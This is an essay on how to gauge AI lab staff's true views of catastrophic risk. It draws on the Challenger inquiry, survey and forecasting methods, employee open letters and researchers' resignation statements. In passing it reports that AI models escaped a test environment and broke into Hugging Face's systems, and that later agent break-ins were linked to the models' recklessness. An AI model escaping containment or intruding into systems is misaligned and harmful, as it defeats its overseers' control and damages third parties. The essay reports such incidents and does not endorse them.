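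The engineers also disagreed with each other, so an official who asked only one of them would have got an answer that depended heavily on which one. For the main engines alone, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to claimed 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100.

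A NASA range safety officer estimated that even carefully built rockets would fail about once in 100 flights, based on 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. NASA officials replied that for a vehicle with people aboard, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The shuttle's full record supports the officer's estimate, since NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, by the end of the programme in 2011.

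Feynman considered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. In the second case, asking managers what they sincerely believed would not have helped, because the engineers below them had the knowledge.

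AI labs can also misjudge a risk because the people rating it lack information. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against biological weapons and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web reported that those filters were missing from contractors' conversations at the time. If the people who set the rating did not know this, they could have given their frank judgement and still been wrong.

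Feynman also described how standards slipped. US aviation rules treated a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. After finding many cracked blades, NASA counted only a complete break as a failure, and by that definition no engine had yet failed. Feynman allowed that the new standard might be safe, but doubted that anyone knew it was. Anthropic changed a threshold from AI that could replace one junior researcher to AI that could replace all its researchers, which raises a similar suspicion. The new threshold is, however, closer to what the company fears, which is AI speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a lab to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short.

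The shuttle is an imperfect guide to AI labs in other ways. Dario Amodei's stated estimate of the chance of disaster may be higher than that of many of his staff, so we can't assume that managers are always more optimistic than their staff. Labs also have nothing comparable to a record of 2,900 similar launches to settle whose estimate is right.

### Better ways to ask

In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, Feynman recalls giving three Marshall engineers and their manager a piece of paper each and asking them to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers' answers were between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and said 1 in 100,000 only when Feynman pressed him. Feynman was an outsider who asked everyone the same question, and nobody could adjust an answer after hearing the manager's.

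A lab could ask for percentages in the same way and publish all of them. METR recommended that Anthropic either allow any percentage or add an option for chances below 1%. Suppose 11 of 16 employees put the chance that a model meets a threshold at 2%, three at 30% and two at 80%. The median is 2% and the average is 17%. The better guide depends on whether the two at 80% know something that the others don't, so a decision-maker needs to see the spread and hear their reasons.

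Neutral wording is easy to adopt. METR suggested dropping the language about ruling a level out and the reference to capabilities that the company did not expect to see. A lab that doubted whether such phrases matter could give a random half of its staff a version that asks which capabilities they *do* expect. Any consistent difference in the answers would come from the wording, although detecting one would take far more than 16 people.

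Anonymity makes it harder to clear up misunderstandings in a survey. Anthropic could contact the five employees only because it knew who had given which answer, and some of them seemed to have misunderstood the question. An outside interviewer could clear up misunderstandings while keeping staff anonymous to the company, by speaking to everyone, including those who gave reassuring answers, and passing on only the totals and some unattributed reasons. The interviewer should record both the first and the revised answers, so that decision-makers can ask why if only the alarming ones change.

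Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to state their real odds. The Brier score, a standard method, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks a model has a 30% chance of completing a certain week-long project by June can expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, if she says 30%. If she says 5% to please her manager, her expected penalty rises to 0.3 × 0.95² + 0.7 × 0.05², or about 0.27. This difference is too small to outweigh the prospect of a promotion, but after a few dozen forecasts the lab would know whose numbers to trust. Scoring also addresses METR's worry that honest staff may be poor judges, though it only works for forecasts with a deadline, such as when a model will gain a capability, and can't be used for extinction.

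### Hiding the answer from the person who asks

Some employees won't trust a promise of anonymity. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a technique called randomised response, which protects them even if the interviewer writes down every name.

Suppose a lab wants to know how many of its staff agree with the statement "our published risk rating is too low". Each employee privately spins a pointer that has a three in four chance of landing on that statement and a one in four chance of landing on its denial, "our published risk rating is not too low". She then truthfully answers yes or no to whether she agrees with the sentence she got, without revealing which one it was.

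If 60 of 200 employees agree with the statement, about 45 of them get the statement and answer yes. Of the other 140, about 35 get the denial and also answer yes, which brings the total to 80, or 40%. The lab sees only this total, but can use it to estimate the share who agree as (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1), where λ is the share who answer yes and p is the chance of getting the statement, here 0.75. The result is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50, or 30%. A manager who saw one employee's yes would know only that there was a 56% chance that the employee agreed, since 45 of the 80 who answered yes do.

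This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 if the lab asked directly and everyone told the truth. To reach 3 points, the lab would need about 900 respondents. With 16 people, the standard error is 24 points, so an estimate of 30% would be consistent with almost none of the staff agreeing or with most of them agreeing.

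The method also fails if people suspect a trick. If one employee in ten says no whatever the pointer shows, the share of yes answers falls from 40% to 36% and the estimate from 30% to 22%.

The value of randomised response depends on how much people would otherwise hide. Suppose a third of those who agree would deny it when asked directly, so that a direct survey finds 20% instead of 30%. With 200 people, the direct survey's typical error, counting both bias and chance, is about 10 points, compared with 7 for the pointer. With 16 people, it is about 14 points, compared with 24 for the pointer. A lab with only 16 people to ask would do better to have an outsider interview them all.

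## What open letters by employees show

A proper survey of a lab's staff needs the lab's permission, but employees can publish an open letter without it, and those at frontier labs have done so several times since 2023. Signatures are not equivalent to votes, because nobody can sign against a letter and the people who sign have agreed only to its text.

### What a signature reveals

A signature on an open letter shows only the minimum that someone is willing to say in public. In July 2026 Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support work on tools that could slow AI development. In September Coxon resigned, accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives, and Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger had publicly backed him. Readers could not have told from the July letter that either man felt so strongly. Jeremy Hadfield,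 who also works at Anthropic, signed the same letter but added that he didn't think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet.

Organisers need wording that their least worried signer will accept. Suppose one researcher wants to halt AI development now, another wants a halt if a model escapes its developer's control, and a third wants only a study of how a halt could work. All three will sign a request for a study, and readers won't learn that the first two hold stronger views.

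Signing in a crowd is also safer than speaking alone. If a company punished three signers at random as a warning to others, each signer's chance of being punished would be 23% in a group of 13 and under 1% in a group of 330. A long list also shows hesitant colleagues that they are not alone, which matters if people wait for others to speak first, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

An open letter can also put pressure on employees to sign when many of their colleagues have. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring back Sam Altman. When 90% of a company has signed, a missing name is conspicuous, and some of the 700 may have signed mainly to avoid standing out.

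### Four letters and what they asked for

The best-known letter on AI risk is a single sentence from May 2023. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% could both have signed. The organisers published only names above a certain level of prominence, so a junior researcher's absence from the list doesn't show whether they agreed with the statement.

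The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 asked AI companies to accept four principles, which Engadget listed: no retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns, an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, a culture of open criticism, and no agreements that stop employees from speaking out. The first was the most demanding because, according to Axios, it would have protected people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", which did not commit it to any of the four.

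In February 2026 staff at Google and OpenAI signed the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had already refused. The signatories argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organisers verified signatures but let people stay anonymous. By February 28, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

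OpenAI then reached its own deal with the Pentagon. Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" (Fortune, 2026), though he runs Anthropic, a rival that had refused the Pentagon's terms. The Decoder reported that more than 100 AI employees at Google sent a separate letter asking for similar limits to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and that he had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Because Dean was sympathetic, writing to him took less courage than it would take to oppose a deal that the chief executive wanted.

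*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, backed by the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signers warned that AI that automates AI research could develop faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such development.

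| Letter | Addressed to | Lab staff who signed | Anonymous | Employers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | The world at large | Three chief executives and many employees | None on the published list | Leaders signed |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | AI companies | 13, current and former | 6 (46%) | OpenAI accepted none of the four principles in its reply |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, 2026 | Google and OpenAI | 666 by February 28, nearly 900 by March | About half, at an early count | OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon |
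| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The US government | 1,134 on the first day, over 1,300 within a week | 267 (24%) on the first day | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

Far more employees signed the two 2026 letters than signed Right to Warn, but the requests were so different that the totals don't show whether staff had become braver. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had objected to Right to Warn, signed the July 2026 letter, commenting that he hoped any new governance tools would not be "expansive or excessive". His views need not have changed for him to object to one letter and sign the other.

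### What anonymous signatures indicate

About half the signers stayed anonymous when a letter challenged their employer, and about a quarter did when two of the main employers agreed with it. This is what one would expect if people hide their names from their bosses. The Hill counted six anonymous names among the 13 on *Right to Warn*, including every signer who still worked at OpenAI. The only current lab employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind. Roughly 50% of signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* were anonymous when a little over 450 people had signed, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

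The July letter complicates this explanation. A GitHub user saved the first-day list of signers and their employers (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Employer's position on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | No immediate comment |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | Endorsed it; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | Endorsed it |
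| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | Declined to comment |

The gap between Google and OpenAI is far too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that an employer's approval makes people less afraid. Meta doesn't fit that idea, because its signers were as willing to give their names as OpenAI's, and its chief scientist was one of them, even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day the letter came out that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. At Anthropic, almost a quarter of signers hid their names from the public even though their chief executive had given his.

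People may have other audiences in mind. One OpenAI employee who signed publicly knew it wouldn't "sit right" with followers who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Others may want to avoid online abuse or protect their chances with a future employer. The organisers can also choose to leave out a name. Another OpenAI employee is listed only as "Roon", his online name. He said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

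The anonymous share can also fail to reflect fear, because the most frightened people don't sign at all. Suppose 100 people at one lab agree with a letter and 40 of them are afraid. If half of those 40 sign anonymously and the other half don't sign, 20 of the 80 signatures, or 25%, are anonymous. Suppose 70 of the 100 are afraid at a second lab, and only 10 of them sign, all anonymously. Then 10 of the 40 signatures are anonymous, which is also 25%. This may explain Meta's low figure, since only 62 of its employees signed.

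Seventy of the first-day signers left comments, five of them anonymously. The anonymous comments were not the most alarmed, as they should have been if fear mainly suppressed alarm. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote under her own name that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google, who also gave his name, worried that his company was making a catastrophe more likely. One anonymous commenter, from Meta, thought people had exaggerated the security capabilities of advanced models. Another, from Anthropic, was terrified. This commenter reported that many politicians still suspected the models' capabilities were marketing, while people inside the labs debated whether AI would be advancing itself beyond their control "in two years or four". Five comments are too few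 to prove much, but they give no sign that the named signers were holding back their worst fears.

### Private concern or company policy

The July letter can be read as private worry becoming public. Staff at competing companies signed it within days of a frightening accident, and many said things that went well beyond its text. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If researchers had been staying quiet because they didn't know how many colleagues agreed, a list of 1,134 names would be a good way to show them.

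By the time the letter appeared, employees could safely take its position at the two labs that supplied most of the signers. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on June 4. Amodei and several of his cofounders signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says instead that OpenAI helped shape the language. The difference matters because researchers might help draft a letter on their own initiative, whereas a company would make sure the result was acceptable to it.

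OpenAI could certainly accept the letter's request, which was for government help and required no company to do anything. Altman wanted government to control the tools for slowing AI and make the decisions about using them. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the labs, "They could just stop." The usual answer is that a lab that stopped alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, and the signers made that point themselves. Other critics suspected incumbents of inviting regulation that would keep out competitors.

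When an employer approves of an open letter, more employees sign it, but each signature is weaker evidence of concern. Suppose half of a lab's staff are seriously worried. Without the company's approval, 10% of the worried sign and 1% of the others, so 91% of signers are worried. With approval, 20% of the worried sign, along with 10% of the others, who agree mildly or want to please their managers. The number of signers nearly triples, but only 67% of them are worried. Staff are no more worried than before, but a reader who judged by the total would think concern had grown a great deal.

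The timing is some evidence that endorsement did not drive the July total. Most of the 1,134 signatories probably signed before either company's endorsement was public, because organisers had to collect and verify the names before the launch. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a count of 1,324 by August 2, so the endorsements and several days of heavy publicity brought in only about 190 more. However, staff may have known earlier what their leaders thought.

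Both readings are probably right about different people. The clearest cases of staff speaking without their employer's backing are the 253 Google and Meta employees who signed on the first day, since neither company had endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. She may have been sincere, but her signature doesn't show that she would have signed if he had opposed the letter.

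### Weak wording and strong headlines

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signers were still "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, in which they agreed that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it. He also thought the public could take "emerging risks" to mean recent security failures while the signers were thinking of extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this critique in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because many signers would not have signed a request for the option to "stop".

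The hedges in a joint letter are weak evidence of how sure any one signer is. The phrase "may need the option to buy time" could be weaker than Gao's view and about right for Hadfield's. Organisers negotiate the wording, and people who wanted stronger language sign anyway because a weak letter with 1,000 names seems more useful to them than a strong one with 40.

News reports made the letter's request sound stronger than it was. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, began by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development, but the letter asked only for the means to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause".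 Mowshowitz described the request accurately but concluded that many employees were "terrified". Some signers who left comments clearly were, but about 94% of the first-day signers left none, so their signatures show only that they accepted the text.

### Nanda's 50 employees

Neel Nanda had said in 2025 that he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for everyone to be shut down. The July letter had far more than 50 signers, including Nanda. He explained that a change of pace might be needed and would take preparation, so having the option was "obviously good".

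The letter doesn't refute his prediction, because its request falls far short of a shutdown. Someone who wanted a shutdown could sign it, but so could Danny Sawyer of Google, who warned that attempts to pace AI development could do more harm than good. On a generous reading, about ten of the 70 comments favour slowing down soon. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that an "indefinite ban on AI development" might become urgent in the near future. Nobody used any of the 70 comments to ask the government to shut down every lab now.

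That doesn't prove Nanda right either. Nobody asked lab employees to sign a call for a shutdown and promised them that 1,000 colleagues would sign too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signers. But anyone could sign that letter, so we can infer almost nothing about lab staff from the total. Circumstances had also changed by July 2026. A researcher who would have refused to call for a shutdown in 2025 might have called for one after the Hugging Face break-in because she had changed her mind, not because she had become less afraid.

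Nanda had also doubted that more statements from lab staff would make much difference to officials. The letter is better evidence against him on this point. A week after it appeared, Representative Josh Gottheimer cited its more than 1,300 signers when he called for mandatory rules, and described "serious warnings from the people building" AI tools, according to his office's *STATEMENT* (2026). He may have wanted such rules already, but the signers gave him support he could cite, and they did so in wording that both their employers and Nanda found acceptable.

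### What share of staff signed

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the number of signers on the evening of July 28 by each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These estimates are rough because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and the last row compares signers from all of Google, including a security officer at Google Cloud, with a headcount close to DeepMind's alone. The 199 Google signers are less than 0.2% of the company's workforce of well over 100,000. The percentages also cover all staff, not just researchers. The Anthropic signers, for example, included a recruiter and an account executive. Mowshowitz thought that far more than 4% of the best-known people at the labs had signed,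 which seems right from the list, but nobody has published a figure for research staff.

Anthropic's higher share could mean that its staff are more worried, feel freer to speak or were following their leaders. It could also mean that the organisers knew more people there.

The other 90% of Anthropic and 97% of OpenAI did not necessarily oppose the letter. Roughly 190 people who had not signed on July 28, the first day, did so within the week, and few of them can have been opposed to it. Others may never have seen the letter, or may have found it too weak, disliked petitions or feared the consequences. Some surely did disagree. If everyone who signed at Anthropic meant it, support among the staff could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%. A lab could get a better estimate by anonymously asking 200 randomly chosen employees whether they agreed or disagreed with the same sentence. If 60% agreed,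 the true figure would probably be within about 7 points of that.

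## Resignation statements and the colleagues who answered them

Researchers who resign can word their statements without anyone else's agreement, no longer need the company's permission to speak, and have often given something up to leave. Their statements can therefore reveal more of what they believe than a signature on a joint letter. But people who write such statements differ from those who stay.

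### What a departure can prove

If a researcher gives up $1 million in shares to leave a lab, this shows that leaving was worth at least that much to her, but not why she left. She would have lost the same sum if she had gone quietly because she was tired or wanted to start a company. Her stated reason is more believable if she could have kept the money by waiting a little, or if she isn't moving to a better-paid job. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was stronger evidence, because he expected to lose money by keeping his freedom to criticise the company, not just by leaving it.

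Researchers who resign are freer to speak candidly, but also to exaggerate. A dramatic statement may bring them interviews, admirers and sometimes a job with a rival. Those who have just given up a fortune also have a motive to believe that the danger was great enough to justify it.

### Who leaves and who explains why

Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are very worried about a catastrophe. In one year, 20 of the worried and 90 of the others leave, so worried people make up 10% of the staff but 18% of the leavers. If half of the worried leavers explain themselves in public and only a tenth of the others do, readers will see 19 statements, 10 of them (53%) from worried people. Every statement may be sincere, but anyone who treats them as a sample of staff opinion will overestimate the share of worried researchers about fivefold. They will also miss the 10 worried people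 who left without explaining themselves in public and the 80 who stayed.

Many of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 did so quietly. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left the company's work on the safety of highly capable AI, and reported Kokotajlo's view that resignations had decimated the group. Few of the eight became known for a public warning. The number of departures doesn't show how many people left in protest, because contracts may have discouraged some from voicing strong objections, and others may simply have wanted a different job. One of the eight, the cofounder John Schulman, said his reason for leaving was not a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI.

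Researchers who stay can be worried too. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He works at the company because he hopes to make that less likely.

### Five people who left

The best-known departures differ greatly in how much an outsider could check.

| Who left | Main complaint | Detail an outsider could check | Known cost |
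|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2023 | AI may escape human control | None about Google | A job late in a long career |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety | His team had struggled to get computing power | His post, though he soon joined Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | It is hard to act on one's values | None | His post |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Personalised advertising in ChatGPT | The advertising itself | Her post |
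| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Labs are racing to build superintelligence | No particular incident of wrongdoing | Unvested Anthropic shares and a career in the industry |

Hinton wrote that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. By his own account, then, his job had made him weigh his words, although he added that Google had acted very responsibly.

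Even after leaving Google, Hinton gave different figures for different purposes. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he said, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%." The second figure, as quoted, has no deadline, so the two may be consistent. He may also have been allowing for the views of less worried colleagues, which is sensible when advising a government. But an official who heard only the 10% figure would not learn that Hinton's own estimate was much higher, and no employer was making him withhold it.

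Leike's complaint was the most useful to an outsider trying to judge a company. OpenAI had publicly promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, so when he said the team had struggled for computing power, a journalist or a director could ask whether OpenAI had kept its promise. He was also reporting firsthand. But his new employer was a competitor that benefited from criticism of OpenAI.

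Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards, warned in his letter that "the world is in peril". According to CNN (2026), he made only vague references to Anthropic and did not say why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no example. He attributed the peril not only to AI but to "a whole series of interconnected crises", as Gizmodo quoted him. The letter gave Anthropic little to dispute beyond his rank. The company thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

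Hitzig left the same week, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The newsletter FutureParty reported that she left over ethical concerns about personalised ads in ChatGPT. People can see whether a chatbot shows ads and then argue about whether the ads do harm. Her objection was not about extinction, so counting her exit as another warning of catastrophe misreports it.

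The two most specific complaints, about computing power and advertising, concerned things that had already happened or that the company had decided to do. Hinton and Coxon warned about systems that nobody has built yet. No document could prove that there is a 10% chance of extinction, in the way one might prove that a lab broke a promise to a research team.

### What Coxon said

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He helped make models more capable by working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of text. He had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026, drawn by its reputation for safety. He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but that competition made trade-offs hard to avoid, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026).

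In the thread announcing his resignation, he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people admit in private that they were afraid. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the passage in full.

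This is a direct accusation of self-censorship. Coxon had worked at two of the labs where he could have heard such conversations, though he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He gave no names, numbers or examples, so "many" could mean six people or sixty, and "fear" could mean an estimated probability of 2% or 50%.

Most of the coverage left out a distinction he made between the companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". If many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the danger, "the people building AI" can't all earnestly believe in it, so his sweeping sentence probably describes Anthropic better than the industry.

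According to The Washington Times (2026), he also thought that recent accidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, had made agreements between American labs to control the pace more viable. But he did not think the United States was on track to prevent a global race, and he called entering its final stretch a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

### The shares he lost and the shares he kept

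Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). If he had stayed two more months, he would have received shares in a company that was about to list on the stock market, so he is unlikely to have left for an ordinary reason that could have waited. Giving up the shares also makes him more credible on this point than researchers who quit after years of vesting, though the value of those shares is not public.

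He still owned shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing at a reported target valuation of more than $1 trillion. Those shares could gain value if frightening statements make investors think that AI is powerful, or lose it if his warning led governments to slow the industry down. His stake makes it hard to treat him as wholly disinterested, but promoting OpenAI seems an unlikely motive, because he had accused the company by name of gambling with people's lives.

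In the same interview Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about what pressure would make it do later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing ahead.

This is consistent with his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly if he thinks that joining the race is irresponsible even for a company that follows all its own safety rules. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him in roughly this way, as someone who thinks the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on it. However, many people who saw only the thread would have assumed he knew of broken rules. He could have prevented this misunderstanding with one more sentence in the thread, and to his credit, he clarified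 the point in an interview the next day.

### The demand for proof

Several journalists complained that Coxon had produced no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted screenshots, emails or an account of leaders ignoring a warning. She also wanted him to propose a law or name a project to shut down. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing non-public about their practices.

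Krietzberg's description is accurate, but it is only a criticism if Coxon was trying to expose wrongdoing. He had seen no compromise of safety at Anthropic, so he had no documents about one to publish. An insider's opinion is also informative. Officials want to know whether the people who train these models expect them to stay under control, and the answer would matter even if every lab had obeyed every rule and no one had yet found a fault in the models.

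The complaint is more persuasive against his claim that executives are privately afraid, because that claim concerns events he says he witnessed. Without naming anyone or revealing a trade secret, he could have said roughly how many executives had confided in him, whether they gave odds, and how their private words differed from what was said in a particular interview. Without these details, nobody can test the claim, and any calm executive can be suspected of hiding terror.

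Forlini nevertheless thought the post had value. She credited Coxon for giving up his shares, and suggested that a statement with few details might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove a case. But this would produce more statements like his, and readers would not learn much more from twenty vague warnings than from one.

At least one more person left publicly within a month. According to LampLighter's news summary, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, quit because he thought the company was not showing "the level of care" that AI needed. His resignation fits Granovetter's model, in which one person speaking out makes the next more willing to do so, but he might have left anyway.

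### The colleagues who answered

Within a day, two Anthropic employees had agreed with much of what Coxon wrote.

Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, began with "Jacob is correct here" before giving his figure of over 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. This last admission suggests that he was not writing only to defend his own work.

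Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity, not on behalf of Anthropic. He thought extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. He attributed the decision to keep going to commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. He wrote that the plan, to the extent there was one, was to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of *Pacing the Frontier*. His account of the letter's intent goes further than its text.

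Marks's most surprising claim was that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". At NASA before the *Challenger* accident, managers had been far more optimistic than their engineers. If Marks is right, AI labs show the reverse pattern, and warnings are reaching senior staff. But he gave no figures, and senior staff may be more concerned because of when they joined rather than what they see in their jobs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. People who joined them early, when the company was small and the subject obscure, were probably more worried to begin with, and they have since become senior. A survey could separate the two explanations by comparing senior and junior staff who joined in the same year.

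OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his essay *An Alien Mind* on September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, so he can't have been reacting to the resignation. He wrote that nobody was ready for what would follow from "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence". According to Nolan, he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might force every company to do so. He gave no probability of disaster. He also continued to argue that labs will need more powerful AI to make its successors safe, which is a reason to keep building it.

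### How much they confirm

Hubinger and Marks confirm that some people at Anthropic, including fairly senior ones, think AI could kill everyone. They give less support to Coxon's deadline of the end of the decade, a little over four years away. Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036, and a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030. Marks's "next few years" is closer to Coxon's timing, but his "could" doesn't specify a probability.

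Hubinger partly disagreed with Coxon about whether the companies are behaving responsibly, because he thought Anthropic was doing its best. He and Marks had also decided to stay, which suggests that they weigh the same danger differently against the good they can do inside.

Neither Marks nor Pachocki explicitly confirmed that senior people soften their words for the press. Marks's remark about seniority implies that executives are worried, but not that they conceal it. In Pachocki's essay, a very senior researcher voices alarm publicly under his own name, which counts against the accusation, but a frightened executive trying to sound sensible might also write in such measured terms. Only someone who knows what Pachocki says in private could tell whether he softened his views for the essay.

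The best outside support comes from Axios, which wrote that its journalists had been talking for months with dozens of people inside these companies, who had sounded increasingly "spooked". This suggests that alarm was common in unpublished conversations. However, Axios did not report how many of these people were alarmed, and worried people may be more willing to talk to journalists.

The replies are also not independent samples of staff opinion. Hubinger and Marks both do safety research at Anthropic, which had more than 5,000 employees, and they were responding to the same post. Colleagues who thought Coxon was badly wrong had good reason to say nothing, because arguing about human extinction with someone leaving on principle, weeks before a stock market listing, would not have helped them.

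Surveys show that more than a few people share these worries. Nolan reports that when the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2022 how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or something similarly severe, the typical respondent said 5%. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about this happening because people lost control of advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording of the question. They still make Hubinger's estimate look less eccentric than many readers assumed.

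Agreement among insiders doesn't make them right. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the recent break-ins by AI agents had generally been security incidents, and that improving security practice might be a more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. In July, Anthropic attributed three such incidents mainly to operational failures, but in September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

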